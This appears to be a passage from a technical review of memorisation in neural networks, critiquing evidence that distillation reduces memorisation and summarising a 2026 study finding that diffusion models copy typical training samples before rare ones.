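The 97.2% is weaker evidence than it looks. Distillation mainly reduces high scores, and images on an increasing trajectory often already have high scores at 32 layers, so they have more room to fall. Lukasik and colleagues also did not test whether the student used any freed capacity for other images. Less memorisation did not always come with higher accuracy. With the same teacher, a 14-layer student's training accuracy fell from 82% to 68% and its test accuracy from 65% to 58%. A 56-layer teacher raised that student's test accuracy to 69% and left its training accuracy almost unchanged, at 81%. A better test would distil the network and measure accuracy separately on Feldman and Zhang's 888 influenced images. If accuracy on those images fell while overall accuracy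 rose, distillation would be reducing useful memorisation as well as harmful memorisation.

### Common images copied before rare ones

In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) found that diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, memorise typical samples before unusual ones, the reverse of what the long-tail argument might suggest. They trained models on 20,000 unique strings from an artificial grammar in which some rules were more common than others. At each checkpoint, they generated 100,000 strings and looked for exact copies of the training data. Copies of strings made from common parts appeared earlier than copies of strings made from rare parts, although every string occurred only once in the training data.

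The same happened with photographs of faces. A model trained on 10,000 images first copied those with common combinations of attributes. Before it began to copy whole images, it also produced common features too often.

These results measure something different from the Feldman score. A diffusion model can produce an exact copy of a typical face, even though such a face usually has a low Feldman score as a classification example. The measure may also be biased towards common samples, because it is based on when a copy first appears in the output. If a model has stored a common and an unusual image equally well but generates common features more often, a copy of the common image will probably appear first.

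The experiments with the artificial grammar also provide some evidence of competition for storage. As copying began, the models temporarily produced fewer valid strings, and the drop was smaller in wider models. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that neurons that had supported general rules, especially rare ones, switched to storing training samples, but they did not trace individual neurons to check this. The models also made many passes over a small dataset, and it is not yet known whether language models that predict the next token show the same preference for common samples.
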